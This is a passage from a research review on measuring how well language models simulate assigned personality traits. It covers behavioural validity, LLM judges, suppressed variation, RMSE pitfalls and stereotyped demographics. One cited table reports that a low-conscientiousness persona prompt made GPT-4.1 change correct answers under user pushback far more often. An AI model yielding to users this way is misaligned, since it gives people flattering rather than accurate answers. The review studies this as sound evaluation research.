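| Consults regulators, journals or official guidance | 30% | 70–92% |
| Asks friends or family about the medication | 29% | 27–86% |
| Appeals to fairness or loyalty | 22% | 47–75% |
| Checks hygiene or other official records | 14% | 46–92% |
| Delays or refuses the medication without doubting the video or stating a condition | 16% | 0–1% |

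In every run, 8 to 11 of the 15 behaviours were at least 20 percentage points more common in the simulations than among people. None was less common by that much, but the behaviour in the last row of the table could not have been, because only 16% of people show it. It almost disappeared from the simulations without counting as a large gap. A study of health misinformation that used these personas would have missed almost all of the people most relevant to it.

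The assigned reflection level affected some decisions. Each additional new puzzle solved multiplied the odds of consulting regulators by 1.33 among people and by 1.40 among Claude Sonnet 5's personas. But the personas consulted regulators 70% of the time, compared with 30% for people, so the association alone would have made the simulation look much more accurate than it was. For other behaviours, the association went in the wrong direction. More reflective people asked friends or family about the medication more often, whereas personas with higher assigned reflection asked less often in five of the seven runs. Of the five reliable links between reflection and behaviour found in people, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini reproduced three and DeepSeek reproduced one.

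This study shows that a model can return the assigned trait scores accurately while its personas make far more uniform decisions than people do. It does not test whether assigned Big Five traits affect behaviour, because its behavioural predictions are about reflection. A persona's extraversion may have shaped its decisions in ways that nobody measured. The coding needs some caution because the reliability check compared two passes by the same panel of models, which measures repeatability, not agreement with human coders. Gemini 3.5 Flash was also both a coder and one of the models under test.

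### Default profiles and the replies a model favours

Checking a default profile means testing whether a model that rates itself as agreeable also tends to give agreeable replies. Song and colleagues did this with eight open models from the Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS families, using 104 real queries to chatbots and advice forums, with five possible replies to each. In earlier research, 681 people had rated how similar the replies were to their own thinking. A reply counted as agreeable, for example, if agreeable people identified with it more. Song and colleagues calculated the probability that each model would produce each reply, then ranked the five traits by the average log-probability of the replies associated with each trait.

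The 44-item and 10-item versions of the BFI ranked a model's traits in much the same order, with an average rank correlation of .77. The questionnaires agreed much less with the reply probabilities, with average correlations of .26 for the longer version and .11 for the shorter. Correlations for individual models ranged from −.80 to .90. Each model's correlation is very noisy because there are only five traits to rank, but the average gap was statistically significant.

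It is less clear that the reply probabilities measure personality. Replies linked to different traits come from different sets of queries, so a trait can rank high because its replies are short or contain common phrases. Song and colleagues still found the gap after adjusting for length, but that adjustment does not remove the effect of predictable wording. To check that the replies relate to the questionnaires, they showed that people's questionnaire scores predicted which replies they said resembled their own thinking. But this is another self-rating, so the people had an easier test than the models. Having the models rate the replies too would have made the comparison fairer.

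Song and colleagues also tried demographic personas. These shifted the questionnaire answers in the same ways as in real people, but did not produce matching shifts in the reply probabilities. Giving a model an age and occupation may therefore not be enough to make it behave with a suitable personality. This result doesn't show whether the same is true when the prompt states trait scores.

*The Personality Illusion* (2025) compared models' self-reports with their behaviour on tasks and found that stable self-reports did not reliably predict behaviour. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* found that how well self-reports match behaviour depends on the trait and the context. Zou and colleagues (2025) compared self-reports with the traits that people perceived in a model. Users' impressions are especially worth collecting for a consumer product because they don't depend on the model's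 description of itself or on another model's judgement.

### Assigned traits that changed test results

Assigned traits can have large effects outside questionnaires, at least when they are extreme. LLM judges could usually tell which of two FATE-5 speakers had more of a trait. In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) measured how assigned traits affect performance on standard tests of knowledge and safety. They gave five models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama-3-70B, a string of adjectives for each trait. The prompt for low conscientiousness included "extremely messy" and "extremely irresponsible".

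The prompts changed the questionnaire scores. GPT-4.1 scored 4.05 out of 5 on conscientiousness with no persona, about 1.1 with the low-conscientiousness prompt and 5.0 with the high one. The table shows test results averaged over several rewordings of the prompts.

| Test | High conscientiousness | Low conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU), correct | 86.2% | 82.2% |
| Questions that invite common false beliefs (TruthfulQA), correct | 79.9% | 66.5% |
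| Commonsense moral judgements (ETHICS), correct | 69.2% | 54.9% |
| Changes its answer when a user disputes it | 29.3% | 76.1% |

A prompt combining low agreeableness, low conscientiousness and high neuroticism lowered GPT-4.1's score on the moral judgements by 26.4 points, while its general knowledge fell by less than 3. (For general knowledge, the paper gives two different sizes for the conscientiousness effect, 1.78 and 0.95 standard deviations. The figures in the table match the smaller one.)

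This is good evidence that a persona prompt affects more than self-ratings, but weaker evidence that the effect comes from a general trait. The low-conscientiousness prompt includes the phrases "extremely careless" and "extremely unsure". A careless character gets questions wrong and an unsure one gives way when challenged, so those two adjectives might explain many of the results in the table. A stricter test would leave out any adjective that describes the behaviour being measured. The prompts also used only very high, very low and neutral levels, so the results do not show whether a target of 40 leads to different behaviour from a target of 60.

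The prompts did not isolate single traits either. The low-agreeableness prompt also lowered GPT-4.1's conscientiousness by about 1.4 points on the five-point scale, so a change in a safety score under that prompt could come from either trait.

Some of Fitz and colleagues' explanations came after the results. Prompting for high extraversion lowered the TruthfulQA score by 4.6 to 9.4 points in three models, which they link to extraverts' concern with the impression they make. But a prompt for neutral agreeableness raised Llama 4's score on the same test by 9.2 points, more than the 6.8 points it lost under high extraversion. If a neutral persona can change a score that much, the high and low personas should be compared with a neutral persona as well as with the unprompted model.

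### Scoring traits from choices and open answers

A researcher can also score a persona's traits from what it chooses or writes, using the same scale as the questionnaire. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) did this for 275 personas in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*. Seventy-five were fictional characters or public figures, and the other 200 each came from a single conversation in WildChat or LMSYS, two collections of chatbot logs.

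Each persona described itself on 18 questionnaire items covering six BFI-2 facets. It then chose what to do in 30 everyday situations, where every option had a fixed score from 1 to 5. Finally, it answered 18 open questions about its behaviour, and another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored the answers against a rubric. The table shows how well the two behavioural scores agreed with the self-report, averaged over facets and four answering models. Concordance is a stricter form of correlation that also falls when two sets of scores differ in their average or spread.

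| Personas | Scenario choices: correlation | Scenario choices: concordance | Open answers: correlation | Open answers: concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters and public figures | .80 | .75 | .71 | .59 |
| WildChat users | .79 | .72 | .67 | .49 |
| LMSYS users | .69 | .61 | .59 | .42 |

These high correlations suggest that an assigned profile carries over from the questionnaire to other tasks. The lower concordance for open answers means that those scores tended to differ in level from the self-report scores or to span a narrower range. A trait-score RMSE computed from open answers could therefore be high even when the correlation is also high.

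The characters and public figures also had outside ratings from votes on the Personality Database website. Self-reports correlated .62 with these ratings, scenario choices .57 and open answers .52, so self-reports matched a character's reputation slightly better than the behavioural scores did. When the prompt stated the traits outright, the correlation for self-reports rose to .95. The behavioural scores also followed the ratings closely under that prompt, with an average correlation across each persona's six facets of .84 to .91, depending on the model.

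These results look much better than those from Song and colleagues partly because Zhang and colleagues gave the models personas, whereas the main comparison by Song and colleagues used default profiles. In the 25-model study by Contreras, which also used default profiles, rating items and scenario items were unrelated. The tasks used by Zhang and colleagues were also closer to a questionnaire. The researchers wrote each situation to measure a particular facet, and a capable model may recognise which option an assertive person should pick. The restaurant and medication decisions in the study by Weatherhead and colleagues did not offer options of this kind.

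One model produced all three scores, so a shared response style could make them agree. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked whether scores for the same facet from different methods agreed more than scores for different facets. They did in 63% to 75% of the tests, depending on the dataset. Most of the agreement therefore seems specific to the facet, but the separation between facets is far from complete.

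An average score for a long text can also hide contradictions. *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior* (Shin, Oh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two essays by a persona meant to be neither extraverted nor introverted. In one, the writer has coffee, finishes some work and talks to a few people. In the other, the writer loves bouncing ideas around, then suddenly wants to be alone. Both essays average out as neutral, but only the first fits the persona.

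To detect this, Shin and colleagues had GPT-4o score every sentence from 1 to 5, then calculated the share of sentences in the target range and the consistency of scores within each text. The share in the target range correlated .91 with the ordinary whole-text score, so it added little information. Consistency correlated only .40 with the whole-text score, so it is worth reporting separately, especially for moderate targets.

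### How far to trust a model as judge

LLM judges are good at telling high from low on one trait but much worse at telling one trait from another. In *Do LLMs Understand Personality?*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked judges how well pieces of dialogue fitted a persona. In the easy cases, the wrong match was the opposite level of the same trait, such as low agreeableness instead of high, while in the near misses it involved a different trait, such as high extraversion.

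| Judge | Opposite trait: all correct | Near miss: all correct | Near miss: pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 44.6% | 78.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 94.9% | 40.9% | 77.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.0% | 26.8% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 77.8% | 36.5% | 71.7% |
| Qwen2.5 with structured scoring | 97.6% | 68.2% | 80.9% |

A near miss counted as all correct only if the judge scored the right match above both wrong ones. Random scores without ties would meet this condition 33% of the time, so GPT-5.4's 44.6% is not impressive.

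The last row uses PRISM, a method by Li, Wei and colleagues in which the judge answers separate questions about the speaker's aim, the speaker's attitude to the other person, and the style of the language. For each question, PRISM uses the probability that the judge assigns to the answer "fits the persona". Much of the jump from 36.5% to 68.2% probably comes from avoiding ties, since whole-number ratings often tie and probabilities rarely do. The last column appears to give half credit for ties, and by that measure the small Qwen model with structured scoring is only 2 points ahead of GPT-5.4.

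Some of the near-miss "errors" may also be reasonable. The dialogues come from BIG5-CHAT, where each speaker has only one assigned trait, and a reply written for a very agreeable speaker can also sound extraverted. But a judge that scores all five traits from one conversation may blend them. Scoring one trait per request could reduce this. The regression of each measured trait on all five targets, described above for questionnaires, would also reveal any such blending in judges' scores.

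Agreement with people is the most important check on a judge. Shin and colleagues compared GPT-4o's sentence scores with the judgements of six annotators on 50 pairs of sentences per trait, and found rank correlations (Kendall's tau) between .67 and .76. If tau is the share of pairs in agreement minus the share in disagreement, GPT-4o and the annotators agreed on about 84% to 88% of pairs. This supports using GPT-4o to rank sentences, but it doesn't show that the scores themselves are accurate.

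Agreement between models is weaker evidence. When Zhang and colleagues replaced their judge with two others, the correlations changed by only about .02 on average, but all three judges could share the same mistakes. They cite a related warning from Contreras that self-reports and LLM judges' ratings can share variation that is absent from human ratings. High agreement between a questionnaire and an LLM judge may therefore overstate how well the questionnaire predicts what people would notice.

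### What to report beside the questionnaire error

A study that draws conclusions about anything beyond questionnaire answers should report at least one behavioural result next to the RMSE. The following details make that result possible to judge:

- **The prediction.** Give the trait, the task, and the expected direction and size, with the date when the researchers fixed them. Include the predictions that failed.
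- **The rates.** Report how often the behaviour occurs at low, middle and high targets, along with the human rates if they exist. List any behaviour that nearly every persona shows or that almost none does.
- **The relationship.** Give the slope or odds ratio with its interval, because a correct rate can hide a missing relationship and a correct relationship can hide a wrong rate.
- **The comparisons.** Run the same task with a neutral persona and with no persona, and keep the default results separate from the assigned ones.
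- **A behavioural trait score.** If judges or scenario choices give scores on the questionnaire's scale, compute their RMSE against the same targets and baselines. Don't average it with the questionnaire RMSE.
- **The judge.** Name the model and publish its prompt. Have people score a sample on the full scale, and include some near misses.

Behavioural tasks and the questionnaire should run in separate conversations so that neither set of answers influences the other. Weatherhead and colleagues put the written decisions first and kept them in view for the later tests. The questionnaires therefore could not influence the decisions, but the decisions could influence the questionnaire answers.

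The number of personas needed is larger than for the questionnaire error, because a yes-or-no behaviour carries less information than a 60-item score. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates *p* and *q* at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

7.84 × (*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)) / (*p* − *q*)²

personas. If 30% of low-extraversion personas and 50% of high-extraversion personas are likely to speak first, that comes to about 90 in each group. The 40 profiles in the sample protocol would be too few, but each extra persona needs only one or two requests here, compared with 480 for the full set of questionnaire runs.

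## Checking whether fixed expectations have suppressed variation

Nearly every persona in the simulations by Weatherhead and colleagues chose to consult a professional about the medication, whatever its profile, while only 69% of people did. A model can produce this uniformity by relying on what Di Cursi and colleagues call a prior, a general expectation about how people answer that shapes its responses regardless of the person described in the prompt. Some priors are unavoidable, because no persona prompt specifies everything. A prior is rigid if it still determines the answers when the prompt contains information that should change them.

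### Where rigid priors come from

One source is knowledge of population averages. Most people are fairly agreeable, so a model that scores everyone as fairly agreeable will usually be close and badly wrong only about the disagreeable minority.

Another source of fixed expectations is the character that a model acquires in training. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* gave the 44-item BFI 20 times each to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 with no persona. The three models' averages were within 0.15 points of one another on openness, agreeableness and neuroticism. GPT-5 averaged 4.69 for conscientiousness and 2.11 for neuroticism, compared with 3.55 and 3.04 in a large human sample. Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026), in *Experiences Build Characters*, argue that instruction tuning imposes a uniform "helpful" persona. They offer this as a reason for their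 study and do not test it, but it is consistent with Zierahn and colleagues' finding that scores shifted towards desirable traits after instruction tuning. A default profile like GPT-5's is not a fault in itself, but it becomes a rigid prior if personas cannot move the scores away from it.

Stereotypes still let personas vary, but they make a persona's answers too strongly correlated with one another. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) compared simulated and real answers to three American surveys. Opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated in the simulations as among people, and party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance.

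Finally, a designer may impose a fixed profile. If a product's system prompt says "always be warm and upbeat", a user who asks for a gloomy detective may get a cheerful one. This is the easiest source to find, since the researcher can delete that line and rerun the test.

### Three kinds of variation

Scores can vary between personas, within one persona from one situation to another, and at random when nothing has changed. A single total combines all three. Suppose real people's scores have a standard deviation of 17.5 points, but a model's personas differ from one another with a standard deviation of only 10. Raising the temperature until each score also has a random standard deviation of 14.4 would bring the total to √(10² + 14.4²) = 17.5. The simulated population's spread would then match the human one, but two-thirds of its variance would be noise.

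Bang and colleagues tried three common remedies for uniform answers: a higher temperature, instructions to be diverse, and backstories. All three weakened the excessive correlations between opinions by making the answers more random. With the Qwen model, the consistency of answers over ten days fell to between 33% and 59% of the human level. The study measured political opinions, not trait scores, but random noise weakens correlations between trait scores in the same way. Researchers can tell restored differences from added noise only by running each persona more than once.

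### How a narrow spread lowers RMSE

RMSE can make suppressed variation look like accuracy. Suppose the measured scores for a trait have the right average, so the only faults are in the spread and the correlation. With *s*ₚ and *s*ₜ as the standard deviations of the measured and target scores and *r* as their correlation, the mean squared error is

*s*ₚ² + *s*ₜ² − 2*r* × *s*ₚ × *s*ₜ

Completing the square turns this into

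(*s*ₚ − *r* × *s*ₜ)² + *s*ₜ² × (1 − *r*²)

Only the squared bracket depends on the spread of the measured scores, and it is zero when *s*ₚ = *r* × *s*ₜ. The error is therefore lowest when the measured spread equals the true spread multiplied by the correlation. The table gives the RMSE as a multiple of the error from always answering the mean.

| Correlation with target | RMSE with the full human spread | Spread with the lowest error | RMSE with that spread |
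|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 1.26 | 20% | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 50% | 0.87 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 80% | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 0.32 | 95% | 0.31 |

At a correlation of 0.5, a model whose personas are as varied as real people has the same RMSE as a constant answer. Halving the spread cuts the error by 13%, even though the scores contain no more information about anyone. A developer who tries 20 prompts and keeps the one with the lowest RMSE may therefore be choosing the least varied personas. This risk is greatest when correlations are modest. At FATE-5's correlations of .97 and above, the spread that minimizes RMSE is almost as wide as that of real people.

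Narrowing is correct if the aim is a best guess about one person. Someone who has read a few of a stranger's Facebook posts should guess that the stranger is nearer the average than the posts suggest, because the posts are weak evidence. But a collection of best guesses varies too little to represent a real population. At a correlation of 0.5, the guesses have only a quarter of the human variance. If the prompt states the target scores, no guessing is needed, so a compressed score means the model has not followed the prompt.

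### GPT-4 as 125 real people

The Facebook study by Di Cursi and colleagues directly tests whether models can depart from their priors. It used four models (GPT-4, Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) and 125 people who had each written at least 25 posts.

The study used runs without posts as a baseline for the model's own prior, and random draws from a reference sample as a baseline for the population's prior. A model that uses the posts should do better than both baselines.

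Giving the models people's posts often made little difference. With the whole questionnaire in one prompt, Gemma's error on neuroticism was 0.65 points on the five-point scale with the posts and 0.63 without them. The posts did reduce some errors, such as Mistral's on extraversion, which fell from 1.32 to 0.88, but no model improved on every trait.

With one item per prompt, the posts reduced GPT-4's overall error on openness from 0.58 to 0.50, compared with 0.68 for the random draws. But its error was about 1.1 for the least open quarter of people, which was worse than that of the random draws, and only 0.2 for the most open quarter.

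Because the errors are lopsided, GPT-4's prior is more likely to have been its own character than the population average. If it had assumed that everyone was average, it would have misjudged both high and low scorers. Giving everyone a score of about 4.6 would produce errors much like the ones observed, because half of the sample scored above 4.25. A score of 4.6 is also close to the default openness of later GPT models. The published errors can't prove this explanation, because they don't show whether GPT-4's estimates were too high or too low.

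There were exceptions. On agreeableness, when GPT-4 received the whole questionnaire in one prompt, the posts improved its answers most clearly for the lowest-scoring quarter, where a prior would help least. Di Cursi and colleagues rightly call this promising but selective.

The study's design is now more useful to readers than its results. The study reports mean absolute error rather than RMSE, so the formula above doesn't apply exactly to its figures. The models are also old, and according to the paper, newer proprietary ones may do better.

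### The right spread with the wrong people

A human-like spread can be just as misleading as a low error. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, examined simulations of specific people in four public datasets, covering political attitudes and economic preferences as well as personality. The typical standard deviation of the simulated answers to an item was 49%, 58%, 63% and 99% of the human one. (Papers often report such ratios of standard deviations. Squaring them gives the variance ratio, so 63% is a variance ratio of 0.40.)

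They then subtracted each item's average human answer from both the real and the simulated answers, leaving how far each person's answer was from that average. In the Megastudy, the dataset with the 63% ratio, the simulated differences explained 4.4% of the variance in the real ones, a correlation of about .21. By the formula, error would be lowest if the simulated spread were roughly 21% of the human spread. At 63%, the simulated answers varied less than a real population's but too much to predict individuals well. This helps explain why giving everyone the item's average answer beat the models in all four datasets.

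Much of the variation the models missed was real. In one dataset, people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61% of the variance in their departures from the average was stable.

Fine-tuning shows most clearly that the spread of simulated answers can increase while their accuracy falls. Training GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers raised the spread in the Megastudy from 63% to 93% of the human level. But the part of the variance that reflected a person's own reaction to a particular question fell from 4.3 percentage points to 1.7. Shuffling real answers among the participants would be an extreme case, since it would preserve the human spread exactly but lose all accuracy about individuals.

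*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* is more hopeful, arguing that the shortcomings of simulated personality diminish as personas become more detailed and realistic. However, its population test measures something different from Ahn and colleagues' study. It compares how average trait scores change with age, and a simulation can reproduce those age trends while getting most individuals wrong. Ahn and colleagues found that detail helped only a little. The share of variance explained rose from 0.1% with an empty persona to 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with a full record of earlier surveys. A simple regression on the same records reached 9.0%. The regression had the advantage of learning from other people's answers to the same questions, but its score suggests that the personas contained information GPT-4.1 did not use.

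### Stereotypes that the trait error misses

*The Personality Trap* shows that personas can keep their assigned trait scores while the rest of the persona follows a stereotype. It started from 826 questionnaires that GPT-4o completed while simulating students. The questionnaire, a 24-item yes-or-no version of Hans Eysenck's, measures extraversion, neuroticism and psychoticism (a trait associated with aggression and antisocial behaviour), and has a fourth scale for socially desirable answering. Five models turned each set of answers into a biography with an age, gender, race, religion and political orientation. Each model then answered the questionnaire as the person it had invented.

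GPT-4o's personas mostly kept their scores, with an RMSE between 0.24 and 0.83 on scales from 0 to 6, equivalent to 4 to 14 points on a 100-point scale. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, had errors of up to 1.92, or 32 points.

The demographics were far less varied. All of Llama 3.2 3B's personas were white men, and 99% of GPT-4o's were white. The researchers then altered the answers to maximize psychoticism while keeping the other scores the same. The share of non-binary personas rose from 29% to 89% for GPT-4o and from 3% to 97% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For GPT-4o, the share with progressive politics rose from 35% to 98%, while average extraversion moved only from 2.16 to 2.17. The researchers know of no research that links high psychoticism with LGBTQ+ identity, and they warn that the models may be treating these groups as pathological.

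Some of the shift may come from the items rather than the trait. A persona with maximum psychoticism says that marriage is old-fashioned, that it would take strange drugs and that it prefers its own way to the rules. A model could reasonably imagine an unconventional person from those answers. But the answers don't indicate gender, and the change wouldn't show up in a trait-score RMSE. For a simulated population, it is safest to set the demographics from real data so the model doesn't have to invent them.

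The personas also took the BFI, which measures traits that Eysenck's questionnaire does not. Agreeableness correlated .86 with Eysenck extraversion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's personas and .45 for GPT-4o's, so Claude's outgoing personas were nearly always agreeable too. Among GPT-4o's personas, the standard deviation of agreeableness was 0.23 points, compared with 0.72 in the large human sample mentioned earlier, a variance ratio of about 0.1. For extraversion it was 1.49 compared with 0.90, a ratio of 2.7. Most of that excess probably comes from the starting questionnaires, where extraversion scores were already clustered at both extremes. A single variance ratio averaged across all five traits would have obscured both the low variation in agreeableness and the high variation in extraversion.

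### Answers that are too orderly

Variation can also disappear within a trait. *Evaluating the ability of large language models to emulate personality* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports what happened when GPT-4 played real people with known Big Five profiles. The emulated scores agreed very well with the people's own, but GPT-4's answers were more consistent than theirs and grouped into more clearly separated factors.

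A person whose assertiveness score is 4 might answer 5, 3, 4 and 4 on the four items, because they love taking charge but dislike controlling things. A model given only the score may answer 4 to every item. The trait error is then zero, but the person's particular way of being assertive is lost. To detect this, a researcher can flip the reverse-keyed items, calculate the standard deviation of each persona's answers within a domain, and compare it with the figure for people. Carpi and De Vincenzo (2026) argue more generally, in *Large language models as psychometric laboratories?*, that simulated answers must reproduce human variability and the relations between traits as well as produce plausible scores.

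Researchers have used structured interviews to try to restore the missing detail. *Generative Personality Simulation via Theory-Informed Structured Interview* asked 357 people 32 open questions designed to bring out personality, such as one about a moment when art had inspired them. The interviews took 34 minutes on average. Seven models then answered the BFI-2 as each person, with the transcript in the prompt. The average correlation with the person's own answers was between .43 and .52, depending on the model.

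The study also compared the interview personas, and personas built in two other ways, with a separate sample of 1,559 people. Personas made from short chat profiles clustered near the centre, while those made from trait adjectives scattered towards the extremes. The interview personas came closest to the human distribution.

One of the study's measures of diversity correlates the human standard deviations with the simulated ones across items, facets or domains. This shows whether the items, facets or domains that vary most among humans also vary most in the simulation, but not whether they vary as much. If every simulated standard deviation were half the human one, the correlation would still be 1. The study also reports the average gap between the human and simulated standard deviations, and on that measure the interviews and the adjectives both did much better than the chat profiles.

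These results illustrate the conflict between realism and RMSE. At correlations of .43 to .52, simulated people with the full human spread would have an RMSE between 0.98 and 1.07 times that of always answering the mean. Judged by RMSE alone, the interviews would seem worthless, even though they clearly give the model information about each person. Even with the interviews, some excess order remained, as correlations between the simulated personality traits and workplace behaviour were often stronger than in people.

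### One persona in different situations

Everything so far concerns differences between personas, but a single person's behaviour also varies over time. The psychologist William Fleeson proposed in 2001 that a trait is best seen as a distribution of momentary states. Extraverts and introverts are both quiet at some times and outgoing at others, but they differ in how often each state occurs. Their averages over a few weeks are therefore stable, even though their behaviour changes from hour to hour. On this account, a persona with an extraversion target of 80 should not show that level of extraversion in every scene.

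An ordinary questionnaire can't test whether fixed expectations have suppressed variation, because its questions are about what a person is like in general. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* comes closer to a test because it varies role and style as well as personality. GPT-5.2 held short conversations under every combination of six personality prompts (five that each set one trait high and one that set none), three roles (chat partner, salesperson or customer in an electronics shop) and three styles (emotional, rational or unspecified). Gemini 2.5 Flash then scored the five traits from 1 to 5 in 1,080 English dialogues and 1,080 Japanese ones.

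Situations mattered a lot for some traits. In the comparison of roles, the role accounted for an estimated 42% of the variance in openness, and the instruction to be open accounted for 25%. For conscientiousness, the style of speech mattered far more than the instruction. For neuroticism, however, the instruction accounted for 93% of the variance in the comparison of roles.

Two results look like suppression. In the salesperson role, the profiles for all the personality prompts except high neuroticism were close together, so the job had removed most of the differences between personas. And when a chat partner was told to be neurotic, the judge gave the maximum neuroticism score whatever the style, though even a very anxious person has some calmer conversations. However, the scale stops at 5, so it may have hidden some variation.

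Agreement between judges also limits what such a study can detect. The researchers had a second model, o3-mini, score the English dialogues. The RMSE between the two judges was 0.57 points for extraversion and only 0.30 for agreeableness, which suggests that they agreed better about agreeableness. The correlations say otherwise, at .82 for extraversion and .50 for agreeableness. A low error with a low correlation is what one would expect if the agreeableness scores hardly varied. (The contrast is not exact, because the two statistics come from different levels of averaging.)

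To measure variation across situations, a researcher can put one persona in several situations, repeat each several times, and use the same judge throughout. The variance of the situation averages includes some noise, which the researcher needs to subtract. Suppose a persona's average extraversion in five situations is 80, 60, 70, 50 and 65. The variance of those averages is 125. If repeats of the same situation have a standard deviation of 10 and each situation is run ten times, noise contributes 10²/10 = 10. Subtracting it leaves a variance of 115, or a standard deviation of about 11 points due to the situations.

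### When low variation is the aim

Whether low variation is a fault depends on the model's purpose. It seems right that a deployed assistant should be stable. Human variation includes boredom and bad moods, and nobody wants a medical chatbot to be less patient on some days than others. An assistant with one character also does not need to resemble a population, so a narrow default profile is not a defect in such a product. Low variation is a fault in a simulated electorate where everyone is conscientious, or in a chatbot whose personality settings have no effect.

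| Purpose | Differences between personas | Changes across situations | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant with one character | Not applicable | Tone adapts, standards don't | Low |
| Chatbot with adjustable traits | As wide as the settings | Tone adapts, settings still show | Low |
| Character in a game or training exercise | As wide as the cast requires | Human-like | Moderate |
| Simulated survey population | Human-like | Human-like, if the study covers several situations | Close to human retest error |
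| Best guess about one person | Narrower than in people | Only those the evidence supports | As low as possible |

The researcher should choose the row before looking at the scores. Otherwise, they can too easily label a narrow spread "stability" or a wide one "diversity" after seeing the result.

### Checks to run on the same data

The following checks need little beyond the answers already collected in a study of assigned profiles. Each check should be run separately for each trait.

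1. **Variance ratio.** Divide the variance of the measured scores across personas by the variance of the targets, after subtracting noise. Suppose that eight-run averages have a variance of 250, single runs of one persona have a variance of 36, and the targets have a variance of 833. The ratio is (250 − 36/8)/833 = 0.29. With 40 profiles and a correlation of .9, the ratio has a standard error of roughly 14%, so 0.9 is not clearly different from 1.

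2. **Slope.** Read the slope of measured scores on targets together with the variance ratio. If the ratio is near 1 and the slope is 0.3, the personas differ as much as they should, but mostly for reasons unrelated to their targets. If the ratio is 0.3 and the slope is 0.5, the model ranks the personas well and compresses them, which a simple rescaling can largely correct.

3. **Error by quarter of the targets.** Report the average error with its sign as well as its size. In a bell-shaped population with a standard deviation of 17.5, the lowest quarter of people average about 22 points below the mean. A model with a slope of 0.5 and no overall shift will score them about 11 points too high and the highest quarter 11 points too low. If only one end is badly wrong, the model's default character is a likely cause.

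4. **A run without the persona.** Include the default-profile baseline described earlier. It also helps to give each persona's measured scores to a different persona and compute the error again, which costs nothing. When Ahn and colleagues reassigned the Megastudy predictions in this way, the variance explained fell from 4.4% to below 0.04%, so the weak signal they had found did belong to the right people.

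5. **Correlations between traits.** Compare the ten correlations among the five measured traits with those among the targets. Independent random targets should give measured traits that are nearly independent, although with 40 profiles a correlation of up to about .3 can arise by chance. Correlations well above the targets' mean that the model is inferring one trait from another. If the model also invents details such as gender, politics or occupation, tabulate them at low and high levels of each trait, because none of the other checks will reveal a stereotype there.
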